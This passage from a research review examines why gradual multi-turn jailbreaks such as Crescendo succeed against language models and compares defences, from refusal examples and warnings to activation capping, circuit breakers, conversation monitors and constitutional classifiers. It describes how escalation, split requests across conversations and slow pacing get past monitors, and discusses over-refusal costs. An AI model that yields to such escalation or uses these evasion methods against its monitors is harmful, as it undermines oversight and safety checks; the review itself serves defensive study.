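The same words were therefore far more successful after a harmless conversation, but only with some models. In the other 500 conversations, which ended with a request for offensive content, the conversation history raised the success rate by 6 to 10 points in three OpenAI models and lowered it by 8 points in GPT-4o and 11 points in GPT-5 mini. These rates are less reliable because the judge counted some replies as successes based on their format. Gemini's low rate describes the whole service, not just the model, because a safety filter sometimes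 blocked the request before the model wrote anything.

Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a harmless opening leads some models to treat the final request as a legitimate continuation. Their experiment fits this explanation but doesn't show that the gradual order mattered, because no condition rearranged the earlier turns. In their preliminary tests, models refused more the more often a conversation mentioned the sensitive topic, which counts against the idea that models simply get used to a subject.

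### Reading the same reply in different contexts

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025), Microsoft researchers, including the inventors of Crescendo, looked for a change of meaning inside an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model represents each fragment of text as a list of 4,096 numbers, which depend on both the fragment and the text before it.

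The researchers trained a probe, a small separate classifier, on these numbers from 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful examples. Each example was one request and one reply. The probe learned to tell whether a fragment of a reply came from the harmless or the harmful set, and it was right more than 99% of the time on new examples of the same kind.

They then took five conversations in which Crescendo had succeeded. If p₁ to pₙ are the user's messages and r₁ to rₙ the model's replies, the researchers gave the model only the last k turns,

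pₙ₋ₖ₊₁, rₙ₋ₖ₊₁, …, pₙ, rₙ

and recorded what share of the fragments in the final reply rₙ the probe classed as harmful. With k = 1 the model read only the last message and reply, and with k = n it read the whole conversation. The final reply was the same every time, yet the share classed as harmful tended to fall as k increased. The sharpest drop usually came when the researchers added just one earlier turn. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt statement of the attacker's goal, the share rose considerably.

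In social judgment theory, this looks more like assimilation than a shift in the model's latitude of acceptance. The model seems to represent the reply as less harmful because of the surrounding context. If its latitude had shifted, it would still represent the reply as harmful but accept it.

The evidence for this is thin, however. It comes from five handmade conversations, all of them successful attacks, and two versions of one small model from 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to some other difference between its training examples and the attacks. The probe was trained only on single turns, so any earlier conversation might change its output. A researcher could check this by placing the same harmful reply after an equally long, unrelated conversation.

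The 2026 study by Li, Zhang and colleagues followed up this work with a different measure, the "refusal direction". This is a pattern in a model's internal numbers that earlier research had linked to refusal. In the model's final layer, the reading was 2.35 for a direct request. It dropped to 0.13 after the first turn of their attack, then to 0.08 and finally to −0.01, so about 94% of the fall came at the first turn. They concluded that a safety failure doesn't require gradual erosion.

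Their attack opens by assigning the model a role and softening the request, so a sudden change at the start is unsurprising. Crescendo begins more innocuously and might produce a slower decline. The follow-up used the same small Llama model for its internal measurements, so neither study shows what happens inside a current model.

### Who wrote the earlier replies?

Weng and colleagues based their attack in *Foot In The Door* on the idea that a small initial commitment lowers resistance to a more serious transgression. This explanation applies only if people made the initial commitment themselves. For example, a woman who reads that her neighbour signed a petition has not committed herself to anything.

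Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether authorship matters by putting the whole conversation into a single user message, without the markers that show which passages the model wrote. The probe's output hardly changed, and the model generally still produced the forbidden content. *M2S* (2025) also reports that multi-turn attacks can work when converted into a single prompt. An attack that succeeds in this form doesn't need the model to have agreed to anything earlier, which counts against commitment as the main cause.

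The content of the earlier replies can still matter. In another test, the researchers left the user's messages in place but prevented the model from using its own earlier replies when it processed the final one. The share of fragments classed as harmful rose in some conversations but changed little in others, where the researchers suspect that the user's messages had most of the influence.

This seems to conflict with Wang and Koch's finding that some models were much more likely to adopt an answer to a moral dilemma when the context attributed it to the model itself. But the planted answer in their experiment was a single digit, so the attribution was almost the only reason to give it weight. The earlier replies in a Crescendo conversation are whole paragraphs, which can establish a subject and a tone no matter who wrote them. The effect of self-attribution also varied between models and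 was weak in most of the newer ones that Wang and Koch tested.

The merged conversations may also have retained clues to authorship, since a long passage in the style of an AI assistant is easy to recognise without a label. A better test would keep the conversation intact, attribute the earlier replies to the model, the user or another AI, and measure how often the model grants the final request.

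### Examples in the context

Language models can learn a task from examples in their context without further training. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier replies act as such examples. Helpful answers then make another helpful answer more likely, and refusals make another refusal more likely. The effect should be about the same whether or not the model wrote the earlier replies itself.

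A simple version of this idea treats each earlier reply as evidence about what kind of conversation this is:

odds of complying now = initial odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Here each L is how many times more likely a reply is in a conversation where the model later complies than in one where it later refuses. Suppose the initial odds of compliance are 1 to 99 and every helpful answer has an L of 2. After five helpful answers the chance of compliance is 24%, and after ten it is 91%. Adding one refusal with an L of 0.1 lowers it to 51%. The rise in compliance doesn't require the model to have any preference for consistency.

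The formula explains why mild questions help an attacker and refusals hinder one, but it doesn't fit two results. It implies that order makes no difference, since the L values can be multiplied in any order, but the mixed series did much worse on three models. It also implies that fifty examples should have far more effect than five, but Temkit did not find this for verdicts.

A more realistic version would give more weight to examples that are recent or similar to the final request, and would account for the model writing the examples itself. A model that refuses a severe question at the start may answer it after several milder ones, and that answer then becomes a useful example for the next request. In this account, small steps matter only because they let the attacker collect helpful answers without collecting refusals.

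A researcher could test whether gradual escalation works because the model learns from examples or because its latitude of acceptance shifts. They could supply helpful answers to all the intermediate questions in advance, then shuffle the question-answer pairs, keeping the most severe one last. If the answers work mainly as examples, the shuffled conversation should succeed about as often as the one that escalates gradually. If the model's latitude has to shift one step at a time, the shuffled conversation should succeed much less often.

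### Safety training on single messages

The attacks may also work because refusal training has mostly used single requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Crescendo on a version of Llama 3 with extra training against harmful single-turn requests, and the attack still often succeeded. They conclude that defences learned from single turns don't generalise well to longer conversations.

Their probe has a similar weakness. It classified single-turn examples almost perfectly, but by the end of a successful attack it classified most of the forbidden reply as harmless. The need to protect a self-image or keep earlier promises can't explain this failure, because a probe has neither need. If gaps in its training examples can make a simple classifier fail this way, similar gaps might make a model's refusal training fail too.

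This would also help explain why models that look equally safe on direct requests can behave so differently in a conversation. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash each refused at least 98% of the requests about illegal activities when there was no conversation history. After four earlier turns, GPT-4o mini granted a third of them, while the other two still granted fewer than 2%.

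## Do defences that protect people also protect models?

Psychologists can help people resist persuasion by exposing them to a weak version of the attack, warning them that an attack is coming, teaching them how persuaders work, or strengthening their attachment to a position. Each method has a rough counterpart for language models, but researchers have tested most of these on attacks other than gradual escalation.

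| What protects people | Counterpart for a model | Does the protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | Examples of harmful requests followed by refusals | Partly, but probably for a different reason |
| Forewarning | A warning in the model's instructions | Untested against escalation |
| Recognising the tactic | Reasoning that names the tactic | Partly, for appeals within a single message |
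| Attachment to a position | Training that gives the model a stable character | Untested against escalation |
| Attachment to a position | Holding the model's internal state near its default | Partly, for attacks that assign a role |
| Having already said no | An early refusal left in the context | Partly, but it backfires on some models |

### Inoculation

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first test of inoculation in 1961. They chose beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. McGuire reasoned that people avoid arguments against such beliefs, so they become overconfident and get no practice defending them. Some participants read weakened arguments against a belief along with refutations, others read arguments in its favour, and the rest got no preparation. After a strong attack on the belief, those who had read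 the refutations held on to it best. Arguments in its favour helped much less, perhaps because they seemed to state the obvious.

In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the research that followed. Inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people with no preparation, by 0.43 standard deviations, and better than people who had read only supporting arguments. Refuting one set of arguments protected people about as well against different arguments as against the same ones, which is useful because nobody can predict every argument. But resistance did not increase significantly when the inoculation made people feel more threatened, or when they were more involved in the issue. Both are supposed to motivate people to prepare a defence, so it is unclear why inoculation works.

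Most current inoculation research focuses on misinformation and teaches people to recognise techniques such as scapegoating. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested short videos with 19,735 people aged 45 and over. People who watched the inoculation videos were better at distinguishing manipulative posts from other posts than people who watched football highlights, and made better decisions about what to share, with effects of about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. A meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation made misinformation seem less credible (d = −0.36) and true information more credible (d = 0.20), but did not significantly reduce people's willingness to share misinformation.

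Many of these experiments ask people whether a post is manipulative, minutes after telling them what to look for. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, instead let people scroll through a simulated feed and recorded what they liked and shared. In four experiments with 3,832 people, a video about emotional manipulation clearly reduced sharing only when every post was written to test that technique. The effect disappeared when the researchers added other forms of manipulation or used real posts.

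Trials on real platforms have been hard to interpret. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports that 60% of Instagram users who had watched at least half of a 19-second video recognised emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of the control group. A similar gap remained five months later. But only about 1% of users answered the question, Instagram's system did not allow full randomisation, and the control group did worse than chance. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, found no meaningful change in what Twitter users posted after two advertising campaigns. They attribute this mainly to the platform, because only about 7.5% of targeted users saw a video. They also found that measuring the effect over different periods could produce significant results in opposite directions.

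Inoculation helps people recognise a technique when somebody asks them about it, but there is much less evidence that they use the skill without being asked, which resisting an escalation attack would require.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A person who decides that everything is a lie will catch every lie. Signal detection theory separates this kind of suspicion from skill. If H is the share of manipulative messages that someone flags, and F is the share of honest messages she wrongly flags, then

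discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve. A higher d′ means that she tells manipulative and honest messages apart better. A lower c means that she is quicker to flag any message at all.

Psychologists disagree about whether inoculation improves discrimination or makes people more suspicious overall. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without increasing general suspicion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* used data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and similar methods left discrimination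 unchanged but made people more likely to call anything false. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without this side effect.

The choice of experiments may explain part of the conflict, but it is hard to tell how much. Any improvement in discrimination is probably small. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation that stressed accuracy made people 0.11 standard deviations better at judging false claims used to delay climate action. It did not improve their judgement of true claims or of false claims that supported climate action.

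Tests of model defences need both measurements too. Suppose a defence raises the share of escalation attacks that a model refuses from 50% to 69%, but raises the share of harmless conversations it refuses from 7% to 16%. The attack success rate has fallen by 19 points, yet d′ is about 1.5 both before and after. The model refuses more often but is no better at distinguishing attacks from harmless conversations. A study that reported only the attack success rate would make this look like a good defence.

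### Giving a model examples of refusals

The closest counterpart to inoculation is to place examples of harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, in the context before the conversation starts. Jordan cites a 2023 experiment by Zeming Wei and colleagues in which adding such examples made attacks succeed less often. Because the researchers added the examples themselves, the result is causal evidence that the technique works.

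Showing a model examples of refusals probably doesn't protect it in the same way that inoculation protects people. A refutation gives a person an argument she can use later, whereas a bare refusal contains no argument, though the model may still continue the pattern of refusing. Attackers can also exploit this tendency to continue patterns. Anil and colleagues (2024) made models more likely to grant harmful requests by showing them hundreds of examples of an assistant complying. If a defender's examples work only by setting a pattern, an attacker may be able to override them with a larger number of opposing examples.

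An experiment modelled on McGuire's could separate these explanations. Some conversations would begin with a short, weakened escalation and an explanation of how it works. Others would begin with arguments for refusing harmful requests, unexplained refusals, or unrelated text of the same length. If explaining the attack helps models as it helps people, models given the explanation should resist escalation best, even kinds that the explanation doesn't mention. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

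AI researchers use the term "inoculation prompting" for a different technique. When developers have to train a model on examples of bad behaviour, they add an instruction that asks for that behaviour. The model then tends to associate the behaviour with the instruction, and shows less of it without the instruction. This reduces the bad habits a model learns in training, but it doesn't prepare the model for a persuasive user.

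### Warnings

A warning can help people resist persuasion even if it refutes nothing. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, describe an earlier review of 12 studies in which people warned before a message changed their minds less than people who weren't. But warnings that reveal a message's topic and position have produced both resistance and susceptibility. People who care little about an issue sometimes move towards the speaker's position before hearing any argument for it, perhaps so that they won't look gullible afterwards.

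The obvious counterpart for models is a warning about gradual escalation in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places at the start of the context. No published experiment seems to have measured how well such a warning works on its own. Experiments on anchoring in models give only a mixed hint, since warnings reduced the bias in some but did not fully remove it in others.

A warning at the start of a conversation may also lose its influence just when it is needed. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, and a Crescendo attack usually takes fewer than ten turns. One suggested cause of this drift is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the context and so has less influence on each reply. Inoculation's protection also fades in people, but over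 weeks and partly because they forget, whereas the model's warning remains in its context word for word.

Repeating the warning might help. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in 23 models from ten organisations during long coding sessions and found that a single reminder largely restored the usual manner of an AI assistant. Compaction, in which software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary, did not reliably do so. But the drift was mostly in the models' tone and how they described themselves, so the result may not extend to refusals. The reminder also strongly affected models that had barely drifted, which suggests it imposes a style instead of undoing the drift.

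Frequent reminders could make the model refuse students and researchers, whose questions often become more specific as a conversation goes on. A fair test would measure how often this happens. It would also compare the warning with an equally long reminder about something else, since in an earlier experiment meaningless filler text alone changed how often models followed an instruction.

### Noticing the tactic

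In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, in which people learn over their lives how persuaders work and use this knowledge when they think someone is trying to influence them. A customer who realises that a compliment is part of a sales pitch interprets it differently. She may still buy the product, because noticing a tactic doesn't oblige her to resist it. Jordan cites studies of negotiation in which people who detected the door-in-the-face tactic trusted the other side less.

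Meincke and colleagues found that reasoning models occasionally named the persuasion attempt in their reasoning, as in "The user is trying to butter me up". Two of the researchers reported that the models complied less often in such cases. This is the closest parallel to persuasion knowledge so far, but it doesn't establish that noticing the tactic caused the refusals. A model may name the tactic mainly when it is already likely to refuse. Researchers could test this by inserting either a sentence naming the tactic or a neutral sentence into the model's reasoning and comparing how often it complies.

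Detection did not protect the models overall, whatever its effect in individual conversations. Appeals to liking still raised compliance, even though the models reasoned before every reply.

An escalation attack is also harder to recognise than flattery, because no single message contains the tactic. The model would have to compare the latest request with the earlier ones and work out where the conversation is heading. Wang and colleagues' experiments with simulated feeds suggest that people who can identify a technique when asked don't necessarily look for it while doing something else. Similarly, a model that can explain Crescendo might still answer the eighth message of an attack as if it were an ordinary question.

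### Attachment to a position

The research on ego-involvement found that people are harder to persuade when an issue touches their lasting values. People also resist pressure better when they have already committed to a judgement. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested this in 1955 with a version of Asch's line-judging task. Participants who first wrote down their own judgement followed the group less often than those who did not. Writing it on a pad that they then erased protected them less than writing it on paper.

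Character training is meant to give a model lasting traits of its own. *Open Character Training* (2025) compared several ways of giving models 11 personas, including training and system prompt instructions. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise each persona from a model's replies, then used eight kinds of prompt to tell the models to break character. Trained personas remained recognisable more often than those based on a system prompt, which were often replaced by the style of a generic assistant.

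This is some evidence that training has a more durable effect than instructions. But an order to break character is direct, while an escalation attack may never mention the model's character. The experiment also measured recognisable traits, not refusals. A model that drops a playful persona and answers like a generic assistant has fallen back on behaviour that its developer probably considers safe. Durability could also become a drawback if the character turns out to have a fault that users or developers want to correct.

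### Holding a model near its default persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried a more direct method, which alters a model's internal activity while it writes. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the lists of numbers that represent the models' replies internally. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for each model's ordinary answers to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

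Their defence, activation capping, prevents this position from falling too low. In several of the model's layers at once, it applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the list of numbers, v is the Assistant Axis (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which brings it back up to 5.

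Lu and colleagues tested the models on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play someone willing to answer it. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in the two models for which they report its effect. It did not lower the models' overall performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

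This is a large effect for a method that needs no retraining, although a 60% cut from a rate of 80% would still let about one attack in three succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same kinds of attack, so the reduction may be smaller on others. None of the four capability tests measured needless refusals. In a related experiment, pushing the models towards the assistant end of the axis made some of them refuse slightly more often, but they mostly redirected the question towards a harmless answer.

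Capping can stop an escalation attack only if the attack moves the model away from its default persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near their default while helping with coding and writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI and self-awareness. Requests for explanations and practical instructions kept them close to the default, and escalation attacks often consist of such requests. A model might therefore produce forbidden content while its position on the axis looks normal, and capping would leave the reply unchanged.

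A case study by Lu and colleagues makes this doubt more concrete. They assigned Qwen 3 32B the role of a broker who helps with insider trading, and at first it consistently gave unethical advice. Ordinary how-to questions then brought it back towards its default persona, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. In an escalation attack, harmless questions are supposed to have the opposite effect and make the model more compliant.

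Persona drift may also depend less on the earlier conversation than its name suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, though the earlier conversation shapes that message. In the gradual persuasion that social judgment theory suggests, each shift would need to carry over to the next step.

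The closest thing to a test of capping against escalation is a handful of replayed conversations in which a simulated user became steadily more isolated, or more convinced that the model was conscious. With capping, the models stopped encouraging the isolation or the belief, and suggested contact with other people or gave more measured answers. But these users were not seeking forbidden content, and their messages stayed the same in the replay, whereas an attacker would adapt to the new replies.

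Capping would also need separate settings for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits set in English don't transfer. If a model's default state in another language lies well above the English limit, capping may do too little, and if it lies below, capping changes even ordinary answers.

Capping lets a message affect the model and then partly cancels the effect, whereas people with firm convictions find fault with a message far from their own position or give it little weight. A capped model may look like such a person, but because the cause is different, success with capping would not be evidence that models have anything like ego-involvement.

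### An early refusal

The human evidence doesn't clearly predict whether an early refusal should protect a model. Refusing a request commits people to a position, which might make them harder to persuade. But in the door-in-the-face technique, refusing a large request makes people more willing to agree to a smaller one.

In observational data, refusing the first message looks like an excellent defence. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) describes five-turn attacks on six models in several languages. The attacks succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations, but in only 6.64% of those that began with a refusal. Models refused the first message 29% of the time, so the success rate in the other conversations must have been about 74%. The paper attributes the difference to the refusal staying in the context.

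But the two groups of conversations probably differed in other ways. A model is more likely to refuse the first message if the attacker is clumsy or the goal is unusually harmful, and either would also make the later messages less likely to succeed. Some of the gap would probably remain even if someone deleted the refusal.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control whether the context contains a refusal. Inserting refusals made models less compliant in experiments by Zeming Wei's team and by Li, Zhang and colleagues. In Jordan's experiments, compliance with the final request after an unrelated refusal fell by 12 to about 30 points in five models, but rose by 10.7 points in Opus 4.5 and 16.8 points in Opus 5. Jordan suggests that, for the Opus models, the extreme request may have made the next one look reasonable by contrast.

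Even where compliance fell, the refusal may not have caused the drop. Haiku 4.5 granted almost none of the final requests after an unrelated refusal, but it also granted only 0.3% after answering a harmless question, so almost any earlier turn may have been enough to lower its compliance. Opus 5 granted about 46% after an unrelated refusal and 10.8% after a harmless question. Refusing seems to have made it more willing to comply, though the change of subject may account for some of the difference.

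The drops in compliance were also a drawback. Jordan's final requests were only for opinions, and under published guidelines, models should not refuse such requests because of their topic. Mistakenly refusing one harmless question may also make a model more likely to refuse the next.

A determined attacker can get past an early refusal. Jordan cites research by Nogueira and colleagues (2026) in which sustained persuasion after a refusal overcame models' safeguards. Removing the refusal is often easier. People remember having said no, but an attacker can delete a model's refusal from the conversation, reword the refused message and send it again. Automated attacks already do this when they retry a turn.

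## Which technical defences stop gradual escalation?

Developers can also protect a model with methods that have no counterpart in human psychology. They can change how it represents harmful text, train it on whole conversations, have a second model monitor the conversation, or spoil the feedback an attacker relies on. Several of these methods work well in tests, but their results against single requests are a poor guide to how well they stop escalation.

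### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers show this gap most clearly. Zou and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. It retrains a model so that harmful text no longer produces the internal activity it used to, which interrupts the reply. If r is the list of numbers that represents a fragment of a harmful reply in the original model, and r′ is the list for the same fragment in the retrained model, the training minimises

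max(0, cos(r, r′))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A second part of the training keeps the lists for harmless examples unchanged.

Circuit breakers reduced the success rate of various single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, even though the training had not included those attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues then ran automated Crescendo attacks on a small Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, 20 for each of ten forbidden goals, and 54.2% succeeded.

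The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different studies with different goals and judges. The Crescendo attacker could also take ten turns and replace a failed message up to ten times. Within the experiment, the same attacks succeeded only slightly more often on the original Llama 3, so circuit breakers gave little protection against them.

The reason may be the training itself, which disrupts text that the model represents as harmful and preserves text that it represents as harmless. The probes showed that the model represents a forbidden reply at the end of a Crescendo conversation as mostly harmless, so the training would tend to preserve it.

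Circuit breakers don't make a model more expensive to run, because they change only its weights. The Crescendo attacker adapted to the model's replies but not to the defence, so an attacker who knew about the circuit breakers might have succeeded even more often. The model dates from 2024, so we can't use its failure rate to estimate those of current models.

### Training on whole conversations

If refusal training fails because it uses single requests, the obvious remedy is to train on conversations. In the simplest version, the training formula stays the same, but x stands for a conversation instead of one prompt. The developer collects conversations that lead gradually to a forbidden request and adds a good reply to the last message of each. The developer also needs equally long harmless conversations with helpful replies, or the model may learn to refuse whenever a conversation gets long.

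It is hard to decide where in a conversation the model should start refusing. If the refusal comes at the third of eight steps in the training examples, the model learns to turn away people with ordinary questions. If it comes only at the eighth, the model may already have provided most of the forbidden content.

OpenAI used new training techniques to make GPT-6 Astra harder to jailbreak. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also describes Astra as much more robust than Sol "across longer trajectories", based on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. A trajectory can be either a chat or a long series of actions by an AI agent, so the claim is only indirect evidence about gradual persuasion.

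This kind of training takes computing time once and adds none per conversation. It is hard to judge how many needless refusals it causes without a matching test on harmless conversations. The most useful way to test whether the training generalises would be to leave one kind of escalation attack out of the training examples and then try it on the finished model.

### One message, one conversation or several

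Unlike training, which changes the model, a monitor checks it from outside. What a monitor can catch depends on how much it inspects at once. Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that inspect only the current turn, inspect a whole conversation, or link several conversations.

Suppose a monitor scores each message by how much it adds towards a forbidden result, and blocks any message that adds more than 15 points. A total above 50 would be dangerous. An attacker sends six messages that add 12 points each. Every message passes, but the total is 72. A monitor that kept a running total for the conversation would step in at the fifth message, when the total reached 60. If the attacker split the messages evenly among three conversations, each would reach only 24, and only a monitor that linked all three would detect the total of 72.

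Keeping a total also catches innocent people. A student who asks 20 questions worth 3 points each reaches 60. The monitor could instead let old points fade:

rₜ = 0.9 rₜ₋₁ + cₜ

Here cₜ is the score of turn t and rₜ is the running total. The student's total now never exceeds 30, while the attacker's passes 50 at the sixth message. But at any rate of fading, an attacker can keep the running total from exceeding 50 by slowing down enough. At 5 points per message, for example, it never exceeds 50, yet the attacker has collected 75 points' worth of material after 15 messages.

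Li and colleagues analysed published attacks to support their argument about linked conversations, but did not test monitors on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a real case. These are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. The outside company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 produce working attacks on known software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. In ten sessions, the testers never revealed the aim and divided the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, in one case partly through separate requests in fresh conversations.

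A less capable model supplied the critical steps in all of these attacks, so Fable 5.1 produced none of them alone. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do as well without Fable's help, in which case the testers gained little from using Fable. But even a monitor that linked all of a user's conversations with Fable would have missed the work done with the other model.

Linking conversations also requires a company to keep and compare records of what each user does, which reduces users' privacy. OpenAI says its safeguards now handle context from several conversations better, and it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more cautiously.

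But inspecting more text doesn't guarantee better detection. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several defences against five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, using 159 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates for some of these defences.

| Defence | How it works | Crescendo | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| QwenGuard | Checks each request and reply separately | 54.7% | 40.4% |
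| Neural Barrier Function | Follows the conversation to prevent a shift towards unsafe content | 75.5% | 50.2% |
| Temporal Context Awareness | Keeps track of risk across turns | 76.1% | 54.2% |
| Backtranslation | Reconstructs a request from the reply and tests whether the model refuses it | 61.2% | 44.6% |
| D-Judge | Rewrites replies to mislead the attacker's judge | 12.0% | 8.6% |

The two detectors that follow the whole conversation did worse than QwenGuard, which doesn't. The detectors also differ in design and training, so this result doesn't show that earlier turns are useless to a monitor. A fair test would run the same classifier on the last turn alone and on the whole conversation. The success rates also don't measure how many harmless conversations each detector would block. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures are useful for comparing defences but don't measure the risk from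 current models.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic has built a much more heavily tested monitor called Constitutional Classifiers, a set of separate models that block harmful content in a conversation. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another that received only the model's output. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its reply.

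*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the model's reply in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing. A reply in coded language may look innocent until it is read with the message that set up the code.

The exchange classifier increased the safeguards' compute use by about 50%, so the researchers added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange first. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute and sends about 10% of exchanges to the larger one. Together, they use roughly 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. Exchanges flagged by the first classifier go to the second instead of being refused, so the first can have a high false-alarm rate.

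In the final version, the first check is a probe on the model's own internal activity, which costs almost nothing because the model has already done the computation. The probe turns the activity at each fragment of text into a harmfulness score. In training, the researchers averaged the score over a window of M fragments,

z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σ (w · hₜ₋ₖ + b), for k from 0 to M − 1

so that a single odd word couldn't make a whole reply look harmful. Here h is the list of numbers inside the model, and w and b are what the probe learns. The second check combines a probe with a separate classifier.

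The researchers paid people to attack each version by looking for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts |
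|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |
| Final version with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 5 |

These attackers could adapt freely and spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version, but none found a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. This is far stronger evidence of robustness than a test with a fixed set of attacks would provide. The ranking of the versions is less certain because the counts are very small, and the guarded models, questions and rewards changed between some tests. Expert attackers outside the programme also found strategies that worked across the questions against the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

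The results cover all the attackers' strategies together, so they don't show how well the classifiers deal with gradual escalation. The probe is a possible weak point. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output. But Crescendo did manipulate the internal activity of the small Llama model that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, though their probe had learned only from single requests and replies. A probe trained on longer exchanges may avoid the problem, but only if its examples include gradual escalation. The classifiers in these tests also covered only weapons, so they would not have stopped an escalation attack aimed at other forbidden content.

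The final version adds about 1% to the computation required, down from 23.7% for the first generation. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, down from 0.38% for the first generation.

These drawbacks can grow sharply when a company makes its safeguards stricter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so it could release the model quickly. When the safeguards trigger, a less capable model answers instead. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes after harmless requests.

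The rate was much higher for some kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of one set of long tasks, and that another tester found it refused almost all questions on biology and cybersecurity. An average over all users can therefore hide a large effect on a few of them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

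### Judging a request afresh

An exchange classifier uses the conversation to interpret a reply. But in an escalation attack, the earlier turns may make a forbidden reply seem acceptable. A fresh-context check removes that influence by showing the latest request or the draft reply to a model that hasn't read those turns.

Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment suggests that a service could resist gradual escalation better by answering only when the model would agree both with and without the earlier turns. Under this rule, GPT-4o mini would have granted at most 0.7% of the final requests about illegal activities, instead of 33.5%. For GPT-4o, the limit would have been 27.4%.

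The calculation works only because those final messages made sense without the earlier conversation. Backtranslation, the closest tested method, avoids this limitation by starting from the model's draft reply. It infers a request that could have produced the reply, gives that request to the model, and withholds the reply if the model refuses.

In Gong and colleagues' tests, Backtranslation lowered Crescendo's success rate from 81.8% to 61.2%, a much smaller improvement than the calculation might suggest. The reconstructed request may sound more innocent than the attacker's goal, and GPT-4o sometimes grants harmful requests even when it reads them on their own. The attacks adjusted to the model's replies, but an attacker who knew about the check could also make every request acceptable by itself, as Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1.

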